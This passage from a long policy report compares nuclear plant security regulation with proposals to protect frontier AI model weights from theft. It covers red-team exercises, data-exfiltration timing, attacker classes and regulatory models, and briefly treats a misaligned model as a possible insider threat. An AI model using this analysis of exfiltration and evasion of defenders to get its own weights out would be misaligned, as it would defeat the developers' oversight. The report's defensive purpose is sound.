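If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second and the file is 2 terabytes, a complete copy takes 18.5 days. The staff stopped the copying after 12 days, so the testers failed, though they left with about 65 per cent of the file. At 100 megabits per second, they would have finished on day 33, eight days before anyone noticed. The result therefore depends on the data limit, and the developer can work out its margin from the recorded times. The defenders took ten days to notice the copying, which a simple "pass" would not show.

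Slow theft is harder to test. At 1 megabit per second, testers could copy only about 0.9 terabytes in 12 weeks, which is less than half the file. The test could instead measure how long the copying continues before anyone notices. If nobody has noticed after 12 weeks, the fact that the copy is unfinished shouldn't reassure the developer much.

The last steps are repair and another test. The NRC's inspectors stay at a plant until it has put temporary measures in place, and a developer could also close the testers' route immediately, even if a proper repair will take months. A second team should later try the same route and look for ways around the repair. Without this retest, the developer would know that it had made the planned repair, but not whether the repair worked. The developer should also look for the same fault elsewhere, because one unprotected server may mean that nobody keeps a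 reliable list of servers.

### Attackers that a red team can't imitate

A red team can imitate an OC3 attacker fairly closely. A large developer can afford ten skilled people for several months, though a team that met only the EU's minimum would have three. The main difference is that testers can't legally blackmail an employee or break into an administrator's home, but they can start with the access that such a crime would have given them.

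A red team cannot fully imitate a state, because the attackers in RAND's two highest classes have far more people, money and time. No red team can plant a recruit in the company five years before the test. It might find an unknown software flaw, but a state may have a collection of them and can choose the one that suits the target.

CISA described its 2023 test of an agency as a simulation of a state's operations. The team got in through a publicly known flaw and a deceptive email, which was realistic in the sense that states also use simple methods when they work. The test showed that a state could have defeated the agency. But if the agency had stopped the team, that would not have shown that it could stop a state, which would still have had better methods available.

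Testers can make up for some of the difference by assuming that the early part of a state's operation has succeeded. The developer gives them control of one server, for example, as if they had used an unknown flaw to take it over. The logic is:

chance of theft = chance of reaching the starting position × chance of theft from there

The test provides evidence only about the second factor. If that factor were 20 per cent, a state certain to reach the starting position would have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding overall, and a state with a one in ten chance of reaching it would have a 2 per cent chance. It is cautious to assume that states will reach the starting position, because RAND's experts thought they were very likely to succeed with an unknown flaw against an average technology company.

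Starting the testers inside the developer's network is a good way to test the inner layers of a defence, which an outside team might never reach in 12 weeks. It also avoids an argument about whether a particular state knows of a particular security flaw. But the choice of starting position can determine the result. Testers who start as an administrator with access to everything will probably win. If they start on a receptionist's laptop, the developer may pass a test that is little like an attack by a state.

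Granting the testers access also puts them in the position of a state that has already broken in, but it doesn't give them a state's ability to hide. If the defenders catch testers who use familiar tools, the test may overstate the developer's security, because a state with its own tools might have escaped notice. The test can also understate the developer's security, because the defenders get no chance to detect the break-in that it assumes. A report on such a test should therefore state the assumption as prominently as the outcome. For example, it could say that the testers started with control of one server and failed to copy the weights. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the company can resist states.

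### What developers could object to

A developer has good reason to worry about confidentiality, because the testers will learn how it stores and protects its most valuable property, and a thief could use their report to steal it. In CBEST, firms remove technical details such as network addresses and system names from reports before sending them to the regulator, and EU regulators can ask for reports without sensitive information. This limits the damage from a leak but makes the findings harder for the regulator to check. An AI regulator could perhaps inspect the full report at the developer's office and take away only a summary.

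A bad result could also drive away customers or help someone sue the developer. Anonymous summaries would protect AI developers much less than they would protect banks, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and readers might guess which one had failed. Delaying publication until the repairs are finished would help more.

A test can also cause disruption, and the EU's regulation acknowledges that it may crash important systems, interrupt services or lose data. But banks run these tests on systems that people need every day, so the risk is a better reason to limit a test carefully than to avoid testing. A developer could reasonably ask the testers to avoid a training run that would be expensive to restart, provided that someone tests the same defences elsewhere.

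One compromise is to make the whole test a purple team exercise, in which the defenders know about the attack and can stop anything dangerous immediately. The two sides can also test a weak point repeatedly until they have repaired it. A company would probably learn more per week this way than from a secret attack. But the exercise can't show whether the defenders would notice an unannounced attack, and at the agency that CISA tested, the defenders didn't notice it. CISA ran the secret attack first and the joint work afterwards, which gets the benefits of both. A developer nervous about live testing might start with a joint exercise, as long as a secret one follows.

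### Who would carry out the tests

The government could supply the attackers. Mitch and colleagues describe an approach with compulsory standards that includes independent government penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break in. Their voluntary alternative would give developers more access to the government's testers. CISA already tests some organisations outside the federal government, and its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an attack that a critical infrastructure operator had asked for.

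The supply of testers could be a serious constraint. If a test like the one in 2023 occupied six people for eight months, testing five developers a year would require 20 people working full time. The team size is a guess, but 20 is large compared with the NRC's 24 qualified cyber inspectors, who cover all the country's nuclear plants and have other inspections to do. Eight of them have less than a year's experience. The EU's rules also allow for a shortage by letting a firm hire testers who don't meet all the requirements in exceptional circumstances, if it deals with the added risk. People who can convincingly imitate an OC3 attack on a leading AI developer are presumably even scarcer, and developers and criminals can both pay them more than a government does.

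Private companies already do some of this work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues disclose that the security company Irregular, which employs three of them, sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to leading AI developers. The disclosure doesn't name the customers or give the test results.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that Irregular, which helped design the study, would profit from such specifications, though independent reviewers checked the work with this conflict in mind. The recommendation is still sensible, because two developers could now both announce that outside experts had attacked their systems when one had faced three people for two weeks and the other ten people for three months. To compare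 the tests, a reader would need to know at least the attacker class, the starting access, the length of the attack, how far the testers got and whether a second test had confirmed the repairs.

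## State attackers and a threat that changes within months

A red team can imitate criminals fairly well but states only in part, so a regulator would struggle to test whether a developer could stop a state. The regulator would first have to decide whether a private company should be responsible for doing so. American nuclear regulators decided in 1967 that companies shouldn't be, and left foreign enemies to the government. RAND's SL5, by contrast, is a level of security for a company's weights that is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Whatever a regulator decides may also become outdated quickly, because AI gives weaker attackers abilities that only stronger ones used to have.

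### The reactors near Cuba

Section 50.13 of the federal regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts companies applying for a reactor licence from having to take measures specifically to protect the plant from attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exemption for plants under a newer licensing system.

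The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) describes the dispute behind the rule. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He said the chance of an attack in 1967 mattered less than the chance between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors. The licensing board asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, whether to consider his objection. Six days later the commission told the board not to, and enclosed a proposed rule that put its existing practice in writing. The commission adopted the rule that September.

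The commission had three main reasons. First, nobody could accurately predict how an enemy would attack, and a civilian company couldn't design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon. Second, by tradition, the military dealt with foreign attacks and all citizens shared the burden. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and the commission didn't want to discuss the rest at public hearings.

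The court upheld the rule. It understood the commission to have concluded that making applicants prove a plant would be safe from foreign enemies for its whole life would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. Applicants still had to show that the plant was secure against their own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

### What attackers can do, not who sent them

The exemption could have excluded most of the design basis threat, since almost any terrorist group that attacks an American reactor is arguably an enemy of the United States. The industry made roughly this argument twice. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the NRC rejected the argument in 1994, when it added vehicle bombs to the profile, because putting up a vehicle barrier is far more practical than defending against a missile.

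In the 2007 rulemaking, industry commenters said that any stronger attacker would conflict with the exemption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the profile describes what attackers can do, regardless of their identity, sponsor or nationality, and that a stronger force is "beyond-DBT" whether or not it belongs to an enemy state. By this logic, a plant has to stop a small armed team within the profile even if a foreign government sent it.

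In practice, the upper limit is still what private guards can reasonably stop, which depends partly on which weapons they may legally use. The agency said it could raise the limit if guards became more capable. But it hasn't always ignored who the attackers are. In 2003, one commissioner relied on the attackers' identity in voting against two weapons.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that challenged the 2007 rule in court, argued that the profile shouldn't be based on what private guards can handle. Other critics suspected the limit was based on cost, which the NRC may not legally consider when it decides how much protection is adequate. The NRC denied this, and the court rejected the challenge. The objection still matters for AI, because a limit based on what a company can defend against may leave out the attackers who could do the most harm.

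### Why the exemption fits AI badly

If a regulator copied section 50.13 word for word, a developer could argue that it had no duty to stop the attackers SL5 is meant for, or many of those SL4 is meant for. Two of the commission's three reasons are also much weaker when applied to the theft of weights.

A bomber heading for Turkey Point would have had to get past the US military, and the attack would probably have started a war. A state that steals model weights works secretly in peacetime, often over the same internet connection that customers use, and doesn't have to get past any armed force to reach the company's servers. If the developer doesn't notice the theft, the government may never know to respond.

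Defending against a state is also more practical for an AI developer than for a reactor's owner. The owner can do little about a missile, but a developer controls many of the weaknesses that a state would use. The CISA team that imitated a state in 2023 got in through a publicly known flaw and a deceptive email. A company can patch the flaw and limit what a deceived employee's account can reach, whoever is attacking.

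The argument from secrecy still holds, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that they won't publish, and a company can't plan for methods it has never heard of. The government therefore has good reason to share the work, though secrecy is a poor reason to excuse the company from doing its part.

### A national sprint to SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that developers could reach SL5 with two to three years of government help. The White House would coordinate the work among the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. The aim is to have the tools ready in case national security comes to depend on them. Developers wouldn't have to use all of them at once, so Nevo expects that preparing them wouldn't in itself slow AI progress.

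The proposal covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. Leading developers can have billions of lines of code, so the National Security Agency would share its techniques for finding flaws in code. Other agencies would release tamper-resistant technology that the government has sometimes withheld, and would help to vet staff. Nevo suggests that vetting may require changes to employment law, for which the NRC's rules provide a precedent.

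The most expensive part is a set of SL5 data centres. The government would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

Nevo also wants quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The attackers would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and developers would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. Such a team would resemble a real state attacker much more closely than any team a company could hire.

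The nuclear precedent for this is the government-owned weapons complex, not the private power plants that the NRC regulates. Government ownership would settle who must pay to defend against a state, but it wouldn't guarantee good security. Three activists reached the uranium building at Y-12, a government site with a large security budget. The NRC also rejected putting federal guards at power plants, partly because a plant would then have two groups of employees under separate command. A data centre where a company's engineers worked alongside government security staff could have the same problem.

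Staffing may be the hardest part to speed up. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry and thinks that strictly compartmentalizing information would reduce productivity too much. She wants new forms of vetting that let foreign researchers stay. Nobody has shown that such vetting would stop a state from recruiting one of them.

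### Whether any company can stop a determined state

In the pessimistic view, no company can protect a file it is using from a state that wants the file badly enough. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought this about the most capable attackers. Some of Nevo's own remarks support this view, although Nevo also believes in the sprint.

A model has to answer users' requests, and every answer reveals a little about it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that cryptographers know, after decades of trial and error, that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable experience with weights. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could run a model for users at all under SL5.

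States can also collect software flaws in ways that criminals can't. In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the systems people use to report flaws to software makers, and learn of flaws before they are fixed. Nevo thought AI developers were especially exposed, because nobody had audited much of the software built into their chips. Some of the tools they relied on came with a warning not to use them where security mattered.

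A developer can't be certain of stopping a state, but the nuclear standard has never required certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2016 that "high assurance" in its security rules meant the same as "reasonable assurance", and that nobody should apply the rules with a "zero risk" mentality. A developer that forced a state to spend $1 billion and several years on a theft would have achieved a good deal, even if the state might eventually succeed.

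If the pessimists are right, the nuclear answer to air attack doesn't help much. The NRC accepted that a plant couldn't stop an airliner and required it to prepare to fight the fire and cool the fuel. A developer has no similar way to limit the damage once a model is stolen. Before the theft, it could keep the model off the internet, run it only at a few isolated sites, or not train it. The regulator would then have to decide whether to accept the risk or restrict the product. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted the risk so that the nuclear industry could exist.

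### Splitting the duty

A third approach makes the developer responsible for defending against attackers up to a certain class and the government responsible for the rest. Thiergart comes close to this when she says that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. This approach is the closest to nuclear practice and probably the best starting point, provided that the regulator draws the line between the two responsibilities the way the NRC does.

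Suppose a developer is responsible for defending against OC3 attackers, a category that includes ten professionals with $1 million, and a state steals the weights by persuading a help desk to reset a password. A rule based on the attacker's identity would excuse the developer, while a rule based on capabilities would hold it responsible because ten criminals could have done the same. The capability rule is better because it doesn't reward a company for blaming a sophisticated foreign government after every theft. It also doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, which can take months and may depend on secret evidence.

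The harder part is making sure that the government does its share. For nuclear plants, that share is already roughly defined. In March 2006 the NRC held an exercise with the FBI and the defence and homeland security departments to settle who would do what if an aircraft attacked a plant. Plants also have plans with local police and must report security events so that federal help is available. The NRC called a fixed boundary between the company's duties and the government's "neither possible nor desirable", because it wanted the two to overlap.

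Even this share is open to dispute. The security rules that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would change how plants account for police support. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that local officers have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. A government that took responsibility for defending AI developers against OC4 and OC5 attacks would similarly need people and a budget for the job. It could supply warnings, staff vetting and tests of the kind Nevo describes. If it supplied none of these, splitting the duty would leave nobody defending the weights against states.

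The dividing line could move as defences improved. If a sprint produced tamper-resistant chips and better vetting, a regulator could reasonably make developers responsible for OC4 as well. The NRC reserved the same option for guards. But a line based on what developers can manage gives them a reason to say they can't manage more, as the nuclear industry did about the violent insider. The regulator would need its own evidence of what developers can manage, and government red teams could provide some.

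### Weaker attackers with better tools

Siegel's worry about the future applies to AI on a much shorter timescale. Rifles and truck bombs work much as they did in 2007, when the NRC last rewrote its public rule, although cheap drones have changed the physical threat somewhat. Hackers' tools can improve a great deal within a year.

In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which people had considered a fairly high bar for a model. RAND estimated in 2024 that one professional hacker (OC2) had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of finding and using an unknown flaw, and that a team of ten (OC3) had a 60 to 80 per cent chance. If a model gives one person the skill of ten, the OC2 estimate is out of date, although that person still has the same budget and only a few weeks.

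Finding one flaw is limited evidence that an attacker could steal the file, since a thief also has to exploit the flaw, move through the network undetected and get the file out. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner because defenders have to evaluate new tools, get approval and coordinate before using them on important systems.

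The NRC's profile lists attackers' weapons and equipment, so the NRC has to revise it when attackers get something new. RAND defines each class of attacker mainly by its people, time and money, and those definitions can stay the same even if $1 million comes to buy a much more dangerous attack. A rule that told developers to stop OC3 attackers would then become stricter without being revised, while a rule that told them to adopt the measures listed for SL3 would become weaker, because RAND chose those measures for the OC3 attackers of 2024.

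The draft SL5 standard also counts a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) as a possible insider, which no nuclear profile does.

### How much notice a regulator gets

Developers can watch for hackers among the users of closed models and block them, but not among the users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. If open-weight models trail the leading ones in cybersecurity by 6.5 months, a regulator that tests the leading models would have about that long before anyone could use the same abilities without supervision.

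The real gap may be longer or shorter, and it can change. It measures how far open models lag behind leading closed ones, not how fast the threat is growing. Some attackers will get around the safeguards on closed models before open models catch up, and anyone who stole a leading model would not have to wait at all.

Still, assuming a gap allows a simple calculation. In the worst case, a new ability appears in the leading models just after the regulator has finished a review. The regulator doesn't consider it until the next review, then has to revise the profile, and developers have to build the new defences. The period during which unsupervised attackers have the ability and developers aren't ready for it is:

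exposure = time between reviews + time to revise + time to build − notice

Suppose revising the profile takes two months, building the defences takes ten, and the notice is the same 6.5 months. All three figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Time between reviews | Exposure in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 36 months, the length of an NRC exercise cycle | 41.5 months |
| 12 months | 17.5 months |
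| 3 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 month | 6.5 months |

On these figures, annual reviews are too slow. Monthly reviews would add little to quarterly ones, because most of the time goes into building the defences. Halving the building time under quarterly reviews would cut the exposure from 8.5 months to 3.5. Quarterly reviews would also fit the timetable of Nevo's exercises and could use their results.

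After September 11, the NRC took more than 19 months to issue its new profile, and plants had another 18 months to comply. At that pace and with the same notice, AI developers would be exposed for about 31 months, even if the regulator began work on the first day.

A regulator can reduce the exposure by describing the attackers it expects once the defences are ready, rather than today's attackers. This works best for defences that take years to build, such as protected chips, which developers could design against OC5 from the start. Developers can change other defences within days, such as limits on outgoing data or the number of people with access, and for these a quarterly revision would be enough. Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, but underestimating attackers may let them steal the weights, whereas overestimating them mainly leads to unnecessary spending.

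### When a defence fails for everyone

A profile can also go out of date because someone breaks a defence that every company uses. Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model finds a mathematical weakness in a widely used form of encryption. The developer tells the government, keeps the method secret and starts switching to a form of encryption that the weakness doesn't affect.

RAND distinguishes its strongest class of attackers partly by expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and this discovery would mean a company had gained something similar from its own model. It wouldn't by itself mean that any attacker could read a developer's encrypted weights, but a profile that assumed only leading states could break widely used encryption would need to be reviewed. So would the risk from old encrypted copies, since a thief who took one years ago could keep it until there was a way to read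 it.

Even the company that found the problem might be slow to fix it. If the switch took seven months, it would take slightly longer than the 6.5 months of notice assumed above. The company might have more than 6.5 months, because the discovery came from an unreleased model and open models would probably take longer to repeat it.

### What should trigger a revision

A regulator shouldn't have to wait for the next quarterly review when something important happens. The NRC's 1994 revision followed an intrusion at a plant, a bombing elsewhere and intelligence about a conspiracy. The AI equivalents are a break-in at a developer, a new kind of attack on another industry, and a warning from an intelligence agency. AI progress suggests two more triggers: a test in which a small team with a new model succeeds at something RAND expected only of a more capable class of attacker, and the discovery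 of a serious weakness in a defence that most developers rely on.

Developers would often be the first to know about these last two, whereas the NRC gets its threat information mainly from intelligence agencies. A regulator could require developers to report such findings, but a developer might be slow to report one that would make its own security rules stricter. Outside testers with access to unreleased models would provide a check on this reporting.

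The profile also has to be easy to change. The NRC's 1994 rule specified that attackers would use a "four-wheel drive" vehicle, and the agency had to amend the regulation to remove those words. The NRC can now update the protected details without a new rule, as long as the changes stay within the regulation's broad, public wording. An AI regulator could publish the attacker classes and keep a protected list of the tools and methods each class can now use.

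Critics called the NRC's arrangement secret rulemaking, and companies objected that the agency could change what they had to build without properly consulting them. The NRC replied that the protected documents were guidance and not legally binding, although plants still have to design their defences around them. It agreed to document its reasons for future changes. Quarterly revisions would make the problem worse, because outsiders would have little time to comment and AI developers might never finish one set of changes before the next arrived. Limiting these revisions to measures that developers can change quickly would ease this.

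## Who could compel a developer to take the test

An attacker profile has no effect on a company that is free to ignore it. Nuclear plant operators have to plan for theirs because they need a licence to run a plant, and the NRC can take it away. No American regulator has comparable power over the security of AI developers, although California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to describe their security.

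### Why nuclear plants comply

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids companies to run a commercial reactor without a licence. The NRC grants one only if it approves the company's security plan. If the company later breaks the rules, the NRC can fine it, order changes, or modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The agency also posts its enforcement actions on its website.

The NRC seldom has to go that far. Mitch and colleagues found that American security regulators mostly give a company time to correct a fault, and keep penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. This helps explain why a plant whose guards lose a force-on-force exercise has normally received only the mildest grade of finding and still fixed the problem. The licensee knows that the agency could shut the plant, which would then earn nothing.

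A licence also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to satisfy the regulator before it starts. Without a licensing requirement, the government has to discover what a company is doing and then justify stopping it. A thief could copy an AI model's weights long before that investigation ended.

The regulator would also have to decide when the duty begins. New nuclear plants currently need a full staff-vetting programme before fuel arrives on site. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting plants wait until just before they load the reactor, since fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage than it was in transit. Model weights have no such dividing line, because they gain value gradually during training. The simplest rule would be to require the security before training starts.

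### What the law asks of AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

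The law doesn't require any particular level of security, so a developer with weak protection could comply by describing it honestly and then doing what it described. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU's code of practice comes closer to a design basis threat, because developers that sign it must specify which attackers their security should stop. However, they choose those attackers themselves. None of these rules requires a developer to demonstrate that it can stop an attacker chosen by a regulator.

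Congress has also considered the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would direct the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write a playbook for protecting highly sensitive AI systems. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) supported the bill. The playbook could describe likely attackers and suitable defences, but developers could ignore it unless another law required them to follow it.

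In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would not require model evaluators to hold a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

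The court test would be hard to meet over a security weakness. Suppose a government red team found a copy of the weights on an unprotected server. The government could show that the weights might be stolen, but probably not that a theft was imminent, let alone a catastrophe. The NRC, by contrast, can require a nuclear plant to repair a fence without having to predict an attack.

### How other industries' rules have failed

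Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They found no single best design, but several regimes had failed in ways an AI regulator could learn from.

The electricity industry adopted voluntary standards after a blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and it relied on them for decades. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and the industry's own standards body asked for the power to enforce them. Congress granted that power in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. AI developers' security policies are now roughly where the electricity standards were before 2005, except that the developers don't share one standard.

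Defence contractors used to certify their own computer security. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found contractors that lacked multi-factor login and protected sensitive information poorly. The Defense Department now makes many contractors pass an outside assessment. Health regulators also found widespread violations once they began auditing organisations that had been assessing themselves.

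Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A regulator of AI developers would need to know how good its testers were, much as special forces members judge the NRC's mock attackers.

A regulator also needs enough staff. The federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60 for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. An AI regulator with 60 inspectors and five developers to watch would have 12 inspectors for each developer. It would still have to find people with the right skills, but it could know each company far better than most regulators know the ones they oversee.

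These lessons come from case studies, which can't show that a particular rule caused a particular result. Mitch and colleagues also did 17 interviews about AI security, but spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their evidence is therefore better on how regimes fail than on how developers would respond to one.

### Four ways to govern AI security

Mitch and colleagues outline four models for AI, from a compulsory regime to voluntary cooperation:

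| Model | Why developers would take part | Who would check | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law would require it | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with government red teams | Suspension of training or deployment |
| Authorisation for federal use | They want to sell to federal agencies | Accredited outside assessors and a federal office | Loss of authorisation |
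| Industry certification | Reputation and pressure from other developers | Outside auditors and an industry consortium | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure |
| Voluntary collaboration | The government offers intelligence, red teams and staff vetting | Nobody has to | None |

They expect the first model to produce the most security and the last the least. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the history of the electricity standards. They also expect the cost to the industry to fall in roughly the same order.

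The federal authorisation model has the advantage that the White House could start it without Congress, through a policy memorandum and changes to purchasing rules. Its top tier, for AI models that handle Secret or Top Secret data, would correspond to RAND's SL5, a higher level than the compulsory model's target. But a developer could avoid that tier by turning down classified work.

Selling to the government also doesn't necessarily protect every copy of a model. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can already use several leading models through approved cloud services, while the developers' internal systems don't have to meet the full set of security controls. A thief would take the weights from those internal systems instead. To prevent this, the authorisation would have to cover every copy of the weights, including those never used to serve government customers.

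Certification by an industry consortium would draw on people who know how the systems work, and they could revise the standards faster than a government could. However, the consortium would have to attract members, which is easiest if it asks little of them. It would also lack the government-authorised powers that the industry bodies for electricity and payment cards could rely on.

### The compulsory model in detail

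Under the compulsory model, Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the thresholds and make the main enforcement decisions. Developers would register their models and report the computing used to train them, which would determine their duties:

| Operations used in training | Main duties |
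|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | A security plan designed to stop state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 10^23 to 10^26 | A security plan that meets baseline standards, and yearly audits |
| Fewer than 10^23 | Registration, baseline standards and self-certification |

Developers can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins, so a regulator could use that estimate to require security in time. But computing is only a proxy for danger. A company can make a smaller model unusually capable by training it on a larger one's answers, and such a model might stay below 10^26 operations and escape the government's tests. Arnold would set thresholds partly by a model's abilities, such as planning strategically or acting on its own. These are closer to the real concern, but nobody can measure them before there are weights to steal.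 A regulator could use computing to decide which developers need protection at the start, then raise the requirement if a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

The baseline measures would roughly match RAND's SL3, and the stricter, performance-based standards would aim for SL3 to SL4. The compulsory model therefore doesn't aim to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. Yet Mitch and colleagues' example of a performance standard is to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, stealing or tampering with weights, which seems to include those operations. If a developer stopped an ordinary state operation but lost its weights to an exceptional one, it could argue that it had met the SL4 target, while the regulator could argue that it had broken the rule. A design basis threat would settle the dispute in advance by specifying what the attackers could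 do.

Red teams from the National Security Agency or CISA could carry out the penetration tests and report the results to the regulator, which would recommend improvements. This would be more independent than the NRC's exercises will be after 2028. But the outline doesn't specify how strong the attackers should be, what counts as failure, or whether a second team must test the repairs. Adding those three things would make the penetration test very similar to a force-on-force exercise.

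Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a summary of lesser ones every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially, which would help uncover faults that a test is unlikely to find, such as a falsified record.

A developer that failed an audit or broke a rule would first get a plan for correcting the fault, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it still didn't comply, fines would follow:

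| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late report of an incident | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core measures in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure or wilful negligence | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes it |

Total fines would have a limit, such as 2 per cent of annual revenue. The earlier invented developer illustrates the effect of that limit. It refused a $50 million security measure because the measure would save it only $10 million on average, leaving a net cost of $40 million. Daily penalties bring a critical fine to $40 million after six days, and from then on buying the measure is cheaper.

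But if the developer's revenue is $1 billion, the limit is $20 million, and the fine reaches it after two days. Paying the fine then costs less than buying the measure. In this example, the fine exceeds the cost of the measure only if revenue is above $2 billion. The limit protects small companies from ruin, which is a reasonable aim, but a small company's weights may be as dangerous as a large one's.

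The power to suspend training or deployment would make up for this, since it has no such limit. A developer that stops serving a model still has the weights, just as a reactor still contains dangerous fuel after it shuts down. A suspension order would therefore have to make the developer keep protecting the weights, and preferably move them off any system that had failed the test. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a service that many people depended on, so it would be useful to be able to halt the next training run while leaving the current product available.

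### Nuclear comparisons without the nuclear test

Published proposals that explicitly apply the design basis threat or force-on-force exercises to AI developers are hard to find. Mitch and colleagues use nuclear regulation as one of their case studies, but their compulsory model has no design basis threat. Nevo's "live-fire" exercises are much closer to a mock attack, but the proposal relies on national security agencies rather than a licensing regulator.

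Arnold, a political scientist, describes developers working towards advanced artificial general intelligence as more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary companies. Arnold objects to current policy because publishing safety plans does nothing to stop a spy. As evidence of weak security, Arnold cites an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. For the riskiest models, Arnold wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearance for staff, and rules that treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated.

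Arnold's proposal would adopt the secrecy and vetting used in nuclear security, but not the force-on-force exercises that test whether the defence works. Y-12 had secrecy, vetted staff and excellent security ratings when three activists reached its uranium building. Arnold is also mainly worried about China, so the government's nuclear weapons sites would be a closer comparison than private nuclear plants.

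### Who could read a secret profile

If a regulator restricted access to an AI attacker profile, as the NRC does with its own, it would still have to let the developer's head of security and the people who design the defences read it. The chief executive would presumably also want to read it before approving the budget.

If the government classified the profile, the group allowed to see it would shrink. Only US citizens can get the security clearance that Mitch and colleagues describe. Staff would also need special secure rooms to discuss the most sensitive intelligence, and some newer developers may not have them. The person best able to find a weakness might be a foreign researcher who wasn't allowed to know which attacker the company was preparing for.

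Intelligence agencies can reduce this problem by writing a "tearline", a version of a secret report that gives the warning but leaves out how the agency learned of it. The government could also check staff for links to foreign intelligence services without giving them a formal clearance, and let the developer decide what access to allow. That might work for foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority. Employment law would limit some checks, such as asking about criminal records on a first job application in California.

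Vetting has some value. A programme that screened people seeking access to chemical plants found at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. But government records can be wrong or out of date, and a check for ties to terrorists or foreign spies may miss an employee who is careless or short of money.

It would probably work best to protect the list of attackers' tools and methods without classifying it, as the NRC does with safeguards information. Most engineers wouldn't even need to see the list. Someone who maintains the limit on outgoing data has to know the limit, but not which foreign operation led the regulator to require it. Still, people who don't know the reason for a rule are more likely to bend it when it is inconvenient, so the security team would have to explain at least the general danger.

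Licensees must currently store and process safeguards information on computers with no network connection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed letting them view it on networked computers if the system holding it meets federal security controls. One of its reasons is that the design basis threat focuses on attackers who don't work for states. That reason wouldn't hold for AI, because foreign intelligence services would be the most interested in a stolen profile.

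Outsiders would learn much less. Under the compulsory model, the regulator would publish a yearly report on common weaknesses without naming companies, and could separately name a developer that failed to comply. Once a developer had fixed the faults, the regulator could also publish the details needed to compare tests, but not the route the testers took. The public would need those details to judge whether the regulator was strict or lenient.

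### The NRC's June 2026 proposal

A regime can also weaken after it has begun. The security rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 would change several requirements for power plants:

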